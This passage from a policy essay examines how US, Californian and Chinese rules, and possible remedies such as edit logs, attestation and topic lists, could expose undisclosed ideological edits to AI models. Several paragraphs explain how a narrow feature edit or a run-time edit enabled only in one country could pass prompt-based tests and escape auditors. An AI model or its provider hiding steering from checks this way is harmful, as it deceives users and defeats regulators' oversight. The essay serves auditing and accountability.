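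The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has proposed a stricter contract clause. The June 2026 version would prohibit ideological manipulation through fine-tuning, system prompts and "other configuration choices", according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The last phrase is broad enough to include a feature edit. The clause would let the government test a model at any time with questions it hadn't shown the contractor, which would make it harder for the contractor to prepare special answers. But these tests would still use prompts, and a model with a narrow edit could pass them.

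The revision also says contractors don't have to supply documentation that contains trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). A contractor might use that exemption to withhold the details of an edit. In any case, a city library isn't a federal agency, so it would benefit only if its supplier sold the same system to one.

#### The FTC's proposal

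The FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement in July that comes closest to the library's problem. US law already prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. In the FTC's view, people reasonably expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company may deceive them by deliberately steering its model towards an undisclosed ideological goal. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists avoiding controversial topics among the FTC's examples of steering. The theory depends on the company's aim, not its technique, so it would cover a feature edit as well as a system prompt. It doesn't cover errors caused by the technology's limits.

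A company could avoid liability by telling users about the steering. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, because the notice has to change what users expect. Arnold & Porter, in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), note that the FTC leaves open how specific such a notice must be. The library's readers would learn little from a general warning that the supplier adjusts some answers, and much more from a notice that the chatbot omits arguments about job losses.

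The FTC can investigate by demanding internal documents. In October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each about security incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. A similar demand to the library's supplier might uncover messages or code that show why the argument is missing. But the FTC would first need a reason to suspect the supplier, and it would find little if nobody had written down the purpose of the edit.

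Sayyed (2026) agrees, in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, that people deserve to know when a system pursues aims they wouldn't expect, but objects that parts of the proposal depart from established law. Arnold & Porter expect companies to argue that terms such as "accuracy" and "objectivity" are too vague and that choosing a model's outputs is protected speech.

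A larger difficulty is that a regulator with the power to decide which changes count as ideological could push companies to remove viewpoints it dislikes. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC treats attempts to correct discrimination as distortions of the truth. A rule requiring companies to disclose every deliberate suppression would leave less room for such pressure, because it would apply whichever side of a debate was missing. The FTC's policy was still a proposal in September, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026).

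#### California and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with the most computing power. It requires them to publish a report with each new model, and the largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A developer might list an edit that removes weapons knowledge as a safety measure in these documents, but it wouldn't have to disclose an edit that removes an argument about wages.

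Congress.wiki's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require broader disclosure by having the FTC write rules on what developers must publish before a model's release and throughout its life. Later updates would matter for feature edits, because a provider can add one long after the first report. According to the summary, companies might redact so much that the disclosures lose their value.

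China's rules require models to suppress some subjects. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the regulator has developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers are safe, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These tests measure answers, so a developer could pass them by editing features. Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, so the regulator could learn about the edit. The measures don't require providers to tell users which subjects the model suppresses.

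Suppression required in one country can also spread to others. Ball and Hackemann suggest that companies may apply the strictest country's rules everywhere to avoid the cost of separate versions. Run-time edits could reduce that cost, because an operator can switch them on only for users in one country. Fewer people would then get restricted answers, but an auditor testing from another country would see no sign of the edit. US agencies may ask vendors about changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the GSA's first draft would have required contractors to disclose them within 30 days of winning a contract, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

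### Possible remedies

A log of edits would give auditors a record they now lack. Each entry could list the date, the features edited, the strength of the edit, any gate, the customers affected and the reason for the change. It should also include test results on related subjects, because a feature's label may not match its effects. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) already advises companies to consider documenting their decisions about steering. FDD wants the FTC to treat records of data sources as evidence for claims of accuracy. Regulators could extend this approach to records of edits.

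A dishonest provider could leave an edit out of its log. Hardware attestation would make this riskier, because any change to the signed weights or serving code would need a matching entry. If the law also required providers to keep the log, a regulator could punish the library's supplier for omitting the wage edit, without having to prove what a balanced answer about wages looks like.

If developers kept a copy of the original model, auditors could compare it directly with the edited version. Storage is cheap, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and one with a trillion takes 2 terabytes. But the original still contains whatever the edit removed, so keeping it may conflict with a legal request to delete personal data, and a thief could use it to recover hazardous knowledge. Developers could keep copies under restricted access for edits to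 political or factual content, and apply different rules to deletions of private data. A copy is also useful only if the developer saved it before the suppression began. If the slant came from the main training, a clean version may never have existed.

With a published list of restricted topics, auditors who can only prompt the model could question it on each topic instead of sending millions of random prompts. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* compares the FTC's approach to letting online platforms set their own moderation rules if they publish them and apply them consistently. To be useful to the library, a list would have to include viewpoints the model avoids as well as topics it refuses, because an entry such as "economic policy" would be too broad to warn readers about the missing argument. Anything left off the list would be as hard to find as before.

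Some remedies suit public repositories better than commercial services. Youssef and colleagues propose a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge", which would give more prominence to models whose publishers describe the changes they made. Honest publishers might value the badge, but a malicious one could make a false declaration. They also want repositories to verify that the stated training produced the uploaded model, which would catch hidden edits more reliably but require much more work. Finally, they suggest models that break if edited without a secret key. This would stop strangers from tampering with the models, but whoever held the key could still suppress a viewpoint.

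Ball and Hackemann add that people need several models to choose from, since no single one can be completely neutral. Competition would also give auditors more models to compare. It would help less if several companies built their services on the same downloaded model, because all of those services would inherit any edit to the model's weights.

Disclosure duties do little when the provider is outside a law's reach or when the government itself orders the suppression. Ball and Hackemann therefore call for standard tests that don't need the provider's cooperation. They want these tests to include political debates around the world and be updated as new issues arise, whereas existing tests mostly cover narrow areas such as Chinese censorship or historical figures. Outsiders testing a closed model would have to rely on prompts alone.
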